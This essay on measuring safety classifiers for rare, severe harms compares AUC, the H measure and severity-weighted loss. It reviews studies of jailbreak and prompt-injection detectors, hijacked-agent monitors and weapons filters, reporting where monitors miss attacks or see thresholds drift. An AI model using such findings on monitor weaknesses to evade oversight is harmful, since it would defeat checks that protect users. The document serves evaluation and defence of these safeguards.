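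### How narrow the distribution has to be

The formula that Hand and Anagnostopoulos give for entering one's own guess can repair this, but only if the operator changes the parameter k as well as the guess. The mean of the distribution is

c̃ + (1 − 2c̃)/k,

where c̃ is the guessed cost share. For a guess of 0.001, the second term is larger than the first until k is near 1,000. The next table keeps the mode at 0.001 and changes only k.

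| k | Average cost share | Middle 90% of miss ratios | H of A | H of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (default) | 0.334 | 0.3 to 38 | 0.29 | 0.025 |
| 12 | 0.084 | 3 to 210 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 102 | 0.011 | 31 to 1,400 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 1,002 | 0.0020 | 210 to 2,800 | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| 10,002 | 0.0011 | 590 to 1,600 | 0.56 | 0.89 |

With the default k, the guess of 999 falls outside the middle 90% of the distribution. B overtakes A when k is about 150. Few people would arrive at that number by themselves, but an operator can use the third column to choose k. They can state the lowest and highest miss ratios that seem plausible, then look for the k whose middle 90% roughly matches that range.

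The row for k = 1,002 is Beta(2, 1000), which is the rejected candidate Beta(2, 1/π1) at this base rate. That candidate belongs to the same family, with k = 2 + 1/π1, so it gets narrower as harm gets rarer. It gives different results when the class labels are swapped, which is a fair objection to a universal standard but hardly matters to a team that always labels harmful items as class 1. Hand and Anagnostopoulos removed this asymmetry by fixing k at 3, but that also removed most of the concentration on severe misses that a rare and severe harm requires.

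These objections apply to the default Beta rather than to H itself, since Hand and Anagnostopoulos advise researchers to choose their own distribution. But people who ignore that advice will use the default, which fails for the harms that worry people most.

### Is a rarer harm a worse one?

A default that did concentrate its weight at c = π1 would have a different problem, because using it would mean assuming that a missed harm is worse in exact proportion to the harm's rarity.

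The main argument for linking the two is that nobody would bother to build a classifier for a rare class if missing it were no worse than a false alarm. There is something to this. A filter is only worth running if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm from its false alarms, which requires

R > (π0/π1)·(FPR/TPR).

So if a sensible operator runs filter A on the million messages, we can infer that R is above 1.7, or above 53 if the operator runs filter B. But this is only a lower bound, and a very weak one for a good filter. It gives no reason to expect a miss ratio near 999, because a filter with few false alarms can be worth running for quite minor harms, even very rare ones.

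Rarity can also change for reasons unrelated to severity. If a platform bans a group of abusive users and the number of threats halves, each remaining threat is as bad for its target as before, but with c = π1 the miss ratio would double. Equally rare harms can also differ greatly in severity. One message in a thousand might advertise a fake lottery on one platform and incite an attack on another, but both platforms would get the same severity distribution.

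Hand, who in 2009 criticized basing costs on class size, gives the example of a fatal disease that a harmless medicine can easily treat. Missing a case is much worse than treating a healthy person, however many people have the disease. Hand and Anagnostopoulos could reply that their default only puts the mode at the base rate and spreads the weight widely around it, but that defence works only because the spread is so wide that the mode hardly matters.

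The case for weighting errors by rarity is stronger when the aim is to measure skill. Powers (2015), in *Visualization of Tradeoff in Evaluation*, compares this weighting to a bookmaker's odds and to the marking of multiple-choice exams. If each question has four options, a right answer can earn three marks and a wrong one lose one, so that guessing gains nothing on average. For a classifier, the same principle gives misclassifying every harmful item the same total penalty as misclassifying every harmless item, so the penalty for each miss is inversely proportional to the base rate. This weighting underlies TPR − FPR, which Powers recommends if nobody has better information about how serious each kind of error is.

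An examiner sets those marks so that a student who guesses can expect a score of zero. They don't imply that a wrong answer does a third as much harm as a right one does good. H already corrects for guessing by dividing by the loss of a useless classifier, so the severity distribution doesn't need to. Powers also finds Hand's distributional assumptions arbitrary. That is a fair criticism of the defaults, but less so of a distribution that an operator has chosen for a reason.

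### Testing on more harm than real traffic contains

A test set with a higher share of harmful items than real traffic changes H through both the loss and the default Beta. The next table shows the two filters, with unchanged ROC curves, on test sets with different shares of harmful messages.

| Harmful share of the test set | Default H of A | Default H of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (as in real traffic) | 0.29 | 0.025 |
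| 1% | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.83 |

The ranking changes somewhere between 1% and 10%. To see which of the two effects is responsible, we can change one at a time.

| Class shares in the loss | Severity distribution | H of A | H of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% harmful | Beta(1.001, 1.999) | 0.29 | 0.025 |
| 0.1% harmful | Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| 50% harmful | Beta(1.001, 1.999) | 0.35 | 0.81 |
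| 50% harmful | Beta(1.5, 1.5) | 0.44 | 0.83 |

Changing the class shares is enough to reverse the ranking, while changing the Beta only moves the values. The shares have this effect because the balance between TPR and FPR depends on R·π1/π0, which is R on a half-harmful test set and R/999 in real traffic. A miss ratio of 1 on the test set therefore leads to the same choice between the filters as a miss ratio of 999 in real traffic. Beta(1.5, 1.5) puts half of its weight above R = 1, so the test gives half of its weight to cases where a miss in real traffic would be worse than 999 false alarms.

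For an operator who thinks a miss really is that bad, the uncorrected test happens to give the right answer, and correcting the base rate while keeping the default Beta would give the wrong one. For an operator who thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, the uncorrected test, in which half the cases are harmful, wrongly favours B. In real traffic at that ratio, the best option with B is to switch it off, while A removes 55% of the loss. The safe procedure is to put the real base rate into the loss and choose the severity distribution separately, based on the consequences of a miss.

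Often the real base rate is itself uncertain. At R = 1,000, the filters remove the following shares of the loss:

| Real base rate | Removed by A | Removed by B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 59% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 90% |
| 1% | 0% | 44% |

So even an operator who is sure about the cost of a miss may need to know the base rate to within a factor of ten. In their paper on clinical priorities, Flores and colleagues suggest setting lower and upper bounds for the base rate and spreading the weight evenly over the log odds between them. If the bounds are one in 100 and one in 10,000, about half of the weight falls below one in 1,000. This seems much better for rare harms than the Beta(2,2) that the *Notes* suggest. Flores and colleagues keep the cost ratio fixed while the base rate varies. Varying both leads to formulas with dilogarithms, functions that few practitioners use, and Flores and colleagues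 consider the results too opaque and slow to compute.

### When some misses are much worse than others

So far, we have assumed that every missed item has the same cost. In practice, items in the same class of harm can differ in severity. Tonneau and colleagues' estimates for Twitter imply that about one hateful tweet in twelve was violently hateful. Hand and Anagnostopoulos mention in the *Notes* that costs may differ between objects, but the H measure does not account for these differences.

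Suppose the 1,000 harmful messages consist of 990 insults and 10 credible threats. Missing an insult is as bad as 10 false alarms, and missing a threat is as bad as 10,000. The average miss ratio is about 110. The next table gives the total loss, counted in false alarms, when filters A and B run at their corners. Flagging nothing would give a loss of 109,900.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
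| Every miss counted at the average | 44,959 | 55,445 |
| The filter catches all ten threats | 4,999 | 50,450 |
| The filter misses all ten threats | 104,899 | 150,350 |

In each column, all three rows have the same TPR and FPR, and so the same AUC, AUPRC and H. A looks better if every miss is counted at the average severity. But if A misses the threats and B catches them, B's loss is less than half of A's. This could easily happen if A mostly recognizes swear words and the threats are politely worded. No choice of severity distribution would make H reveal this difference, because H only uses the share of each class that scores above each threshold.

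The average is good enough only if the filter is equally likely to miss mild and severe items. Otherwise the test set needs severity labels. The simplest correction is to weight each harmful item by its severity when computing the TPR, which then becomes the share of total harm that the filter catches. For filter A, this share is 96% if it catches the ten threats and 5% if it misses them, while the ordinary TPR is 60% in both cases. The rest of the calculation stays the same, and the loss still uses the average miss ratio.

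Such a test needs many severe examples. If a filter catches 60% of threats in the long run but the test set contains only ten, the measured share of threats caught has a standard error of about 15 percentage points. Reporting a separate TPR for threats at least shows how uncertain the estimate is, which a single weighted average would hide.

A wide Beta is the wrong way to represent a class in which some misses are mild and others severe. The H measure assumes that one cost share applies to all messages at a time and that the operator picks the best threshold for it. The filter can't distinguish insults from threats within a mixed class, so it has to use one threshold for both, and only the average severity of the missed items counts.

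The operator also has to average miss ratios rather than cost shares. The average cost share in the example is 0.09, which corresponds to a miss ratio of only 10, because a cost share can't fall below zero however severe the threat. Averaging cost shares would underestimate the harm from misses by a factor of about 11.

### When people disagree about the cost of a miss

Experts may also agree that all misses in a class are equally bad but disagree about how bad they are. Flores and colleagues give an example from breast cancer prevention. Guidelines recommend the drug tamoxifen when a woman's estimated risk is high enough, but they have used thresholds of 1.66%, 2% and 3%. If these thresholds are read as cost shares, they imply that a missed case is as bad as about 59, 49 or 32 unnecessary treatments. These ratios differ by less than a factor of two, but the default Beta for a rare condition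 would put less than 3% of its weight between the lowest and highest thresholds.

Flores and colleagues would average the loss only over a range like this one, because practitioners cannot easily estimate or justify how spread out a Beta should be. They also criticize Hand and Anagnostopoulos for recommending the same spread to everyone as "a sensible default value" without measuring anyone's uncertainty. The ends of a range are easier to discuss, since a threshold is too low if the harm from acting on it would outweigh any realistic benefit, and too high if no patient would want to be that certain before acting.

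The range of cost shares can change which model looks best. Flores and colleagues tested four models on breast cancer data, one of them trained with a built-in threshold of 2%. Over all cost shares, that model's average loss was 0.0415, compared with 0.0263 for the other three. For cost shares between 1.66% and 3%, it had the lowest loss, 0.000545 against 0.000662.

*Weighted Brier Score* (2024), which also averages loss over a Beta, compares several Betas on clinical data and finds that Beta(3,15) and Beta(2,8) rank the models alike, but differently from Beta(4,3) and the uniform distribution. It concludes that a distribution broadly consistent with clinical use is sufficient. But Beta(3,15) and Beta(2,8) have the same mode, 0.125, and similar means, 0.17 and 0.20, so their agreement is a weak test of how much the spread matters. For filters A and B, distributions with the same mode of 0.001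 give opposite rankings. A broadly consistent distribution is also harder to choose when the plausible miss ratios run from 10 to 10,000.

An operator who sets a range for the miss ratio, such as a moderation team that puts it between 50 and 500, still has to decide how to spread the weight within that range.

| Weight between R = 50 and R = 500 | H of A | H of B |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over cost shares | 0.59 | 0.41 |
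| Spread evenly over orders of magnitude | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| The same, with a false alarm at a fixed price | 0.59 | 0.69 |

The last row differs from the one above it only in the unit of loss. So far, the costs of one false alarm and one miss have always summed to 1. When a miss gets worse on this scale, its cost can barely rise, so the cost of a false alarm falls instead. This scale suits treatment decisions in which patients agree about the value of survival but differ over how much they mind the side effects, as Flores and colleagues discuss for prostate cancer. In moderation, reviewing a flagged message usually has a fairly steady cost, while people disagree about the harm from a miss.

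Hand's derivation allows for this, because it starts with two costs that can vary in total as well as in ratio. He weights each cost share by its probability times the average total cost at that share. He then assumes that the total doesn't depend on the share, so the weight depends only on the probability. This assumption fails if the cost of a false alarm is fixed, because the total is then proportional to 1/c, where c is the false alarm's share of the total.

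For example, suppose R is equally likely to be 10 or 1,000, and the operator will learn which before choosing the threshold. The losses for the million messages, counted in false alarms, are as follows.

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| R = 10 | 4,999 | 10,000 (switched off) |
| R = 1,000 | 400,999 | 99,950 |
| Average | 202,999 | 54,975 |
| Average with each pair of costs scaled to sum to 1 | 428 | 504 |

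If a false alarm always costs $1, the operator expects to lose about $148,000 more with A than with B. A still looks better on the scale that H uses, because it divides the losses at R = 1,000 by 1,001 and those at R = 10 by only 11.

An operator for whom false alarms are always equally bad can correct this by dividing w(c) by c in both the loss and the reference loss. With the default Beta, the correction raises H from 0.29 to 0.48 for filter A and from 0.025 to 0.41 for filter B. B still scores lower than A because the default's probabilities remain concentrated on mild harms, but the gap is much smaller.

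The filters tie at a miss ratio of about 140, so the ranking depends on these choices for the team whose range is 50 to 500. Plotting both filters' losses against R would show the team where the filters tie. The team could then discuss whether a miss is worse than 140 false alarms, which is easier than debating the shape of a distribution.

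## What do tests of harmful-content filters and misuse monitors show?

Tests from 2025 and 2026 repeatedly show filters and monitors with a high AUC catching few harmful items, or raising mostly false alarms, at the threshold an operator would use. They provide much less evidence on Hand's objection, because none of them checks whether weighing errors differently for each filter makes AUC rank the wrong one highest.

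### Hijacked agents at a 2% attack rate

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested detectors that read the record of an AI agent's tool calls and flag sessions in which someone has redirected the agent. They first audited eleven earlier evaluations of such detectors. In the test sets that contained both positive and negative samples, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share. Successful attacks probably make up a small share of real sessions.

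They ran their own tests on AgentDrift, a set of synthetic agent sessions whose test pool has 831 attacked and 825 harmless sessions. They fixed each threshold on training data, measured the TPR and FPR, and used these to calculate the precision at lower attack rates. One of the detectors is AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that uses a language model to check whether each of the agent's actions serves the user's request. The last row below uses AlignmentCheck's own decision rule, and the other rows use thresholds meant to catch 80% of attacked sessions.

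| Detector | AUC | TPR | FPR | Precision at a 2% attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies in the full text | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 100% (at least 77%) |
| Neural network on the sequence of tools | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% |
| Logistic regression on tools and behaviour | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 7.6% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 77% | 17% | 8.3% |
| Logistic regression on behaviour only | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5.4% |
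| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5.4% |

The detector with an AUC of 0.879 raises 12.2 false alerts for every correct one. Ranking the detectors by AUC gives almost the same order as ranking them by precision, with only the two detectors near 8% precision swapped. So in this experiment AUC was a fair guide to which detector was better but a very poor guide to whether any of them was good enough. Ranking by AUPRC, recomputed for a 2% attack rate, reverses the AUC order of one more pair. AlignmentCheck with Llama has an AUPRC of 0.089, while the regression on behaviour alone has 0.152 despite its lower AUC.

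A detector with low precision can still be useful. The one with a precision of 7.6% is worth having if a missed hijacking is worse than about 12 false alarms. At the thresholds in the table, it also has a lower loss than the neural network if a miss is worse than about 80 false alarms, because it catches more attacks.

Precision depended as much on the kind of harmless session as on the attack rate. The regression on tools and behaviour flagged 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions chosen to resemble attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary, 7.6% with the benchmark's mixture, and 3.9% if all were hard negatives, so the choice of harmless sessions alone could triple the reported precision.

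The near-perfect result in the first row is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each kind of session in AgentDrift had its own generating template and a detector could recognize attacked sessions by their wording. When Abbasi and colleagues applied the detectors trained on AgentDrift to AgentDojo, a benchmark of recorded agent runs, all of them had AUCs between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either benchmark, had an AUC of 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude.

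Those two AUCs are practically equal, but under the monitors' own decision rule the Llama version raises far more false alarms. With Llama, AlignmentCheck flags 90.0% of the hijacked runs and 17.3% of the harmless ones. With Claude, it flags 88.3% and 3.8%. At a 2% attack rate, precision is 9.6% with Llama and 32% with Claude, although the second figure is uncertain (20% to 59%) because there were only 392 harmless AgentDojo runs. At these settings, an operator would prefer the Llama version only if they considered one miss worse than about 390 false alarms. On AgentDrift, the Llama version has the higher precision, so a team can't pick a monitor from one benchmark, whichever measure it uses.

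### Jailbreak detectors at a low false-positive rate

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model to produce something it would normally refuse. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that look for jailbreaks in the protected model's internal activity. They ran each detector on four open models and twelve families of published jailbreaks, with thresholds set on prompts from real users.

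The detector MTK had an AUC of 0.942 for one family on Llama-2 and 0.918 on Llama-3. At a nominal FPR of 5%, it caught 11.4% of that family on Llama-2 and 0.2% on Llama-3. This is possible because a detector that catches nothing until the FPR reaches 5%, and everything after that, still has an AUC of 0.95. The Llama-2 result is close to that extreme. Lowering the threshold slightly raised the TPR from 11% to 100%, while the measured FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%. Someone who could accept an FPR of 8% could therefore have relied on the AUC for Llama-2.

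In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20% at a nominal FPR of 5%. At a nominal FPR of 1%, no detector caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average across the twelve families, although average AUCs were as high as 0.962.

Comparing MTK with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's hidden states, shows when AUC gets the order wrong.

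| Protected model | AUC, MTK | AUC, probe | TPR at 5%, MTK | TPR at 5%, probe | TPR at 1%, MTK | TPR at 1%, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.935 | 0.950 | 57% | 70.5% | 12.5% | 36% |
| Llama-3 | 0.962 | 0.938 | 74% | 68% | 17% | 42% |
| Mistral | 0.943 | 0.881 | 61% | 51% | 16% | 29% |
| Vicuna | 0.912 | 0.889 | 55% | 40% | 37% | 19% |

The detector with the higher AUC also does better at a 5% false-alarm rate on all four models. At a 1% rate, the other detector does better on Llama-3 and Mistral. The 1% figures are rough because Tehabsim and colleagues measured false alarms on 500 prompts, so a 1% rate is only five false alarms.

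On Llama-3, the two detectors resemble filters A and B from the earlier example. Suppose 1,000 of a million prompts are jailbreaks, spread evenly over the twelve families, and an operator can run either detector at its 1% or 5% setting. With the FPRs that Tehabsim and colleagues actually measured, the probe at its 1% setting has the lowest loss for miss ratios from about 10 to 86, and MTK at its 5% setting has the lowest loss above that. Choosing by AUC would select MTK in both cases. The probe is probably the better choice for jailbreaks that yield mildly offensive text, and MTK for those that yield help with a weapon.

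AUC looks like an even worse guide to performance at the 1% setting when a cruder detector is included. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a baseline that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability. On Llama-2, its average AUC was 0.574, barely better than chance, but it caught 17.1% of jailbreaks at the 1% setting, while MTK, with an AUC of 0.935, caught 12.5%. The baseline caught every jailbreak in one family but did poorly on most of the others. Neither AUC nor an average over families shows this difference, and the average would change if attackers used some families more than others.

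### When a better classifier on average is worse at the threshold

Letting a model reason before it answers usually makes it more accurate. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, tested whether this holds at a low FPR. They had the same models classify text with and without written reasoning, using the probability of the final label as the score. For a version of Llama-3-8B trained to detect unsafe text, the TPR at an FPR of 1% was 13.8% with reasoning and 40.0% without. On a related task, detecting answers that a source document doesn't support, the ROC curves cross. Reasoning generally gives the larger area under the curve, but below an FPR of about 1% the model does better without it.

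Chegini and colleagues attribute the loss to overconfidence. As a model reasons about a harmless text that it will eventually flag, its estimated probability of harm rises steadily, in one example from 9% to 99%. But extreme scores alone can't lower the TPR at a fixed FPR, because that TPR depends only on the order of the scores. Reasoning must also be moving some harmless texts above harmful ones near the top of the ranking, or giving so many texts the same score that no threshold can separate them.

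Ties probably explain another of their results. When they asked QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100, the TPR at 1% FPR fell to zero on several datasets. Sorting texts by stated confidence gave much the same order as sorting them by label probability, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. But if more than 1% of the harmless texts share the highest stated confidence, every threshold that keeps the FPR below 1% flags nothing.

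Reasoning doesn't always hurt detection. On CovidQA, a set of questions about Covid research, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, at a false positive rate of 1%. Averaging the model's scores with and without reasoning caught 79.2%, and on the other datasets the average did about as well as the better of the two methods.

Results on prompt injection, text that tries to override a model's instructions, vary even more between test sets. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained many detectors on one pool of data and tested them on that pool and on three unfamiliar sets. One combined detector had an AUC of 0.91 on the familiar data but a TPR of zero at an FPR of 1%. That TPR is weak evidence because the familiar test set contains only 40 harmless prompts, so an FPR of 1% allows no false alarms and a single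 odd prompt decides the result. The detector also had a TPR of zero at that FPR on an unfamiliar set with 384 harmless prompts, which is better evidence, though its AUC there was only 0.78.

In this study, AUC often favored the same model as the true positive rate (TPR) at a 1% false positive rate (FPR). Of two fine-tuned language models, DeBERTa had the higher AUC on the familiar data (0.986 against 0.982) and the higher TPR (74% against 55%). RoBERTa led on both measures on the 384-prompt set, with an AUC of 0.868 against 0.854 and a TPR of 44% against 34%. The choice of test set mattered more than the choice of measure. A detector from LLM Guard, a publicly available security toolkit, had the best AUC and the best TPR at a 1% FPR on a standard injection benchmark. When the test used harmless prompts written to resemble injections, the detector caught no injections at a 1% FPR and 0.3%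 of them at a 5% FPR.

### Thresholds that stop working

In most of these studies, researchers set the threshold on one collection of harmless items and hope that the FPR will be the same on another. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds for an FPR of 5% on 200 curated instructions and then running the detectors on prompts from real users. MTK's FPR was between 12% and 27%, depending on the model. On a second collection of real prompts, 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model had an FPR above 5%. Setting the thresholds on the same number of real prompts gave a lower FPR, so the small sample wasn't the main problem.

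Setting the thresholds on real prompts brought the FPR back to about 5% but lowered the TPR. MTK's average TPR fell from 96.5% to 57% on Llama-2, and the probe's fell from 76.5% to 40% on Vicuna. Much of the detection reported in curated tests had depended on thresholds that would flag far too many real users.

The same filter can also have very different FPRs for different groups of users, so an average over all users is a poor guide to what a chemist, for example, will experience. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filters raised the refusal rate on production traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Their FPR was 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26% on the much harder chemistry questions from GPQA.

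A threshold can fail even when the prompts stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on one version of a language model, set the threshold for an FPR of 1%, and then replaced the model with an updated version. Across 18 cases covering 16 public updates, the FPR at least doubled in ten cases and fell by more than half in one, while AUC never changed by more than 0.0058.

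In the worst case, the FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12% while AUC went from 0.917 to 0.911. An update that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change AUC, but it pushes many harmless prompts over the fixed threshold. In a million prompts with 1,000 harmful ones, false alarms would rise from about 10,000 to 151,000, and the TPR would rise from 40% to 79%. The update therefore lowers the loss for an operator who thinks a miss is worse than about 360 false alarms, which suggests that a 1% limit on the FPR was too strict for that operator. The opposite failure is more dangerous and easier to overlook. In the one case where the FPR fell sharply, the TPR dropped from 74% to 37%, while AUC went from 0.978 to 0.973.

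Correcting the threshold takes little work. Shire and Kim ran the stored harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold again, which brought the FPR back to within about 2% of its target value in all nine cases they tried. This doesn't restore the old TPR exactly. In the worst case above, the TPR ended at 35%, a little below the original 40%. The stored set also has to be free of harmful prompts, because a threshold for an FPR of 1% depends entirely on the top 1% of scores. When high-scoring harmful prompts made up 1% of the stored set, the new threshold flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

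Sometimes the ranking fails along with the threshold. Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of an agent's tools from their detectors to imitate a deployment with new tools. With every name hidden, the neural network's AUC fell from 0.936 to 0.674 and its FPR rose from 4.5% to 74%. The regression on behaviour alone doesn't use tool names, so its AUC stayed at 0.830, now higher than the neural network's. AUC would have revealed this problem only in a test with unfamiliar tools.

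### What developers report

Anthropic's later work on its weapons filters is very different from a comparison by AUC. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report that their final system would refuse 0.05% of production traffic, down from 0.38% for the earlier generation. They set thresholds for several of the systems they tested so that each flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The flag rate includes correct flags as well as false alarms, but when harm is this rare, it is a good upper limit on false alarms and can be measured without labelling the traffic.

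The evidence on misses comes from people paid to break the system. Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the earlier generation of filters, or 0.019 per thousand, and 2 in 226,000 queries to a redesigned filter, or 0.009 per thousand. The redesign may well be better, but with only two vulnerabilities found, chance could explain the difference. This rate indicates how hard it is for determined people to get past the filter, which matters more for weapons than the TPR, the share of a fixed list of harmful prompts that the filter catches.

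Google DeepMind's work on misuse of Gemini comes closer to what Hand recommends. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They used a weighted average of error rates both to choose thresholds and to compare the classifiers, with the same weights for every classifier. The stated weights are 50 for the FPR on ordinary traffic, 5 for the share of attacks missed, and 2 for the FPR on harmless security questions that resemble attacks. They say they chose these weights because attacks are rare and they want almost never to block ordinary requests.

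These weights count the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate, but ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks. Matching the weights to the loss formula for ordinary traffic gives a miss ratio of π0/(10·π1). One missed attack then counts as much as about 100 false alarms if one request in a thousand is an attack, and as much as about 1,000 if one in ten thousand is. So we can't tell from the weights alone how severe Kramár and colleagues think a miss is. Like the proposal to set c at the base rate, the weights make each miss count for more relative to a false alarm as attacks get rarer.

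The published test errors don't follow from the stated weights, either. Recomputing them from the separate error rates gives the published values only if misses have a weight of 2 instead of the stated 5. The next table compares the published and recomputed errors for the four classifiers with the lowest published error.

| Classifier | Published error | Error with the stated weights |
|---|---|---|
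| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 3.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 4.1% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 2.38% | 3.9% |
| Rolling attention probe with maximum scoring | 2.50% | 3.6% |

Flash stays first, but the order of the other three reverses. Gemini 2.5 Pro rarely flags ordinary requests but misses more attacks, so it does well only when misses have little weight. Changing the weight of a miss by a factor of 2.5 was enough to decide whether a large language model or a probe that needs little compute came second, and people disagree about severity by much more than that.

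Researchers who build guard models, which are language models trained to classify prompts and responses, mostly report error rates at one threshold. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, report precision, TPR, FPR, AUPRC and F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and TPR) for a model adapted to Taiwanese usage. Their main result is that the model had an FPR of about 0.2%, compared with about 3.9% for the strongest competitor. The lower rate amounts to three or four false alarms among some 1,700 harmless test prompts.

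In their data, 7.18% of prompts are unsafe, which they describe as the natural rate in conversations with AI. But annotators confirmed only 48 of the 21,012 distinct prompts they took from a Taiwanese chatbot as unsafe after automatic screening, or about 0.2%. At that base rate, a filter that catches every unsafe prompt and has an FPR of 0.2% would have a precision of a little over 50%, compared with about 97% at a base rate of 7.18%. *StepShield* is unusual in calculating precision. One of its weaker monitors catches 86% of rogue behaviour but has an FPR of 78%, so 8.9% of its alerts are correct, compared with 8.1% for random selection.

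F1 is more common than AUC in this literature. In the audit by Abbasi and colleagues, eight of the eleven evaluations report some form of F1, and only four give any ROC or precision-recall summary. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, explains why both false positives and false negatives matter and then gives its main results as F1 scores. Hand's objection to AUC doesn't apply directly to these papers, but F1 has a similar defect. With calibrated scores, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half the filter's best achievable F1. Using that threshold treats a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm if the filter's best F1 is 0.8, and 4 times as bad if it is 0.4. As with AUC, the relative weight of the two errors depends on the classifier, and neither ratio suits a severe harm.

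Even a simple error rate can be miscalculated. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) recalculated the results of 21 classifiers that use text similarity to judge the actions of AI agents. The original code had estimated each false positive rate (FPR) by drawing a line between neighbouring thresholds on the ROC curve. Counting the actual decisions changed the FPR of 19 classifiers. For one, it fell from 50% to 1.5%, or 23 false alarms among 1,500 harmless items.

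TPR is also harder to interpret when a filter can refer traffic for review as well as block or allow it. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) examined a filter with a TPR of 94.8% and an FPR of 11.7%. The filter blocks very little itself and refers 68.5% of the test traffic for review. Its TPR therefore measures the share of attacks that reach a reviewer, and the damage prevented depends on what the reviewer does. A simpler set of rules in the same study, which made final decisions, had a TPR of 61% and an FPR of 6%.

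No published evaluation of a harmful-content filter or misuse monitor seems to report the H measure. The eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited don't report it, and neither do the newer studies described here. Seventeen years after Hand proposed the measure, there is no direct evidence on whether using it would change which filter a safety team picks.

### Is the inconsistent weighting to blame?

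These gaps between AUC and performance at the threshold don't confirm Hand's argument, because they could occur even if AUC weighed errors identically for every filter. If it put most of that weight on severities the operator doesn't face, a high AUC would still be compatible with a TPR near zero at an FPR of 1%, and the detectors on Llama-3 would still swap ranks between FPRs of 1% and 5%.

Filter B has a lower loss than filter A even when both are judged with the same weights. AUC implies a different set of weights for each filter. If we average the two sets and apply the result to both filters, the losses per million messages are 236 for A and 86 for B, compared with 401 and 100 under each filter's own weights. AUC still misranks the filters for someone who thinks a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, because its weights lie at much higher miss ratios. A fixed distribution in the same place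 would mislead them just as badly.

The same check would work on real filters. An evaluator would calibrate the scores of two filters, find the severity distribution that AUC implies for each, and compare the filters' losses under each distribution and under the average of the two. If the filter with the higher AUC has the lower loss in all three comparisons, the inconsistency didn't change the ranking of that pair, and any remaining disagreement with the operator is about the range of severities. The most interesting pairs have crossing ROC curves and similar AUCs, because a small difference in weights could change their order. Abbasi and colleagues have published the score from every call to their monitors, so analyzing those detectors wouldn't require new experiments.

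The two versions of AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo give some idea of what H would add. Using only the TPR and FPR of the monitor's own decision rule, and a 2% attack rate, the published default Beta gives an H of 0.095 with Llama and 0.35 with Claude. Their AUCs, based on finer scores, were nearly equal at 0.930 and 0.934. H clearly separates the two monitors and gives the higher value to the one most operators would want.

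But the size of the gap in H again depends on the default's heavier weighting of mild harms. At a miss ratio of 10, the Llama version removes 5% of the operator's loss and the Claude version removes 70%. At a ratio of 100, they remove 62% and 72%. Above about 400, the operator does best to review every session, whichever monitor is available. A team worried about severe hijackings would therefore find only a modest difference between the monitors, even though the default H is nearly four times as high for one as for the other.

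## Which other measures suit rare and severe harms?

The alternatives to AUC and the default H measure all depend on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm, but only some require the evaluator to state this ratio. For rare and severe harms, the most useful alternative is probably a plot of each filter's loss over a range of ratios, because the ranking of two filters often changes within the range that people find plausible.

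### TPR at a fixed FPR

The simplest alternative is to set a limit on the FPR, find the threshold that just meets it, and report the TPR at that threshold. Chegini and colleagues use a limit of 1%, arguing that a safety filter that flags 10% of harmless requests would degrade the service for millions of users. They cite privacy research in which attacks meant to reveal whose data a model was trained on looked strong by average accuracy but identified nobody at realistic thresholds.

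| Limit on the FPR | TPR of filter A | TPR of filter B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60% | 1.9% |
| 1% | 60% | 19% |
| 5% | 62% | 95% |
| 10% | 64% | 95% |

If both filters actually run at the same FPR, they raise the same number of false alarms, so the one with the higher TPR has the lower loss at every miss ratio. A team makes its judgment about severity when it chooses the FPR limit. Moving from A at 0.1% to B at 5% adds about 140 false alarms for each extra catch, so a team that could use either filter but insists on 0.1% is acting as if a miss were less bad than 140 false alarms.

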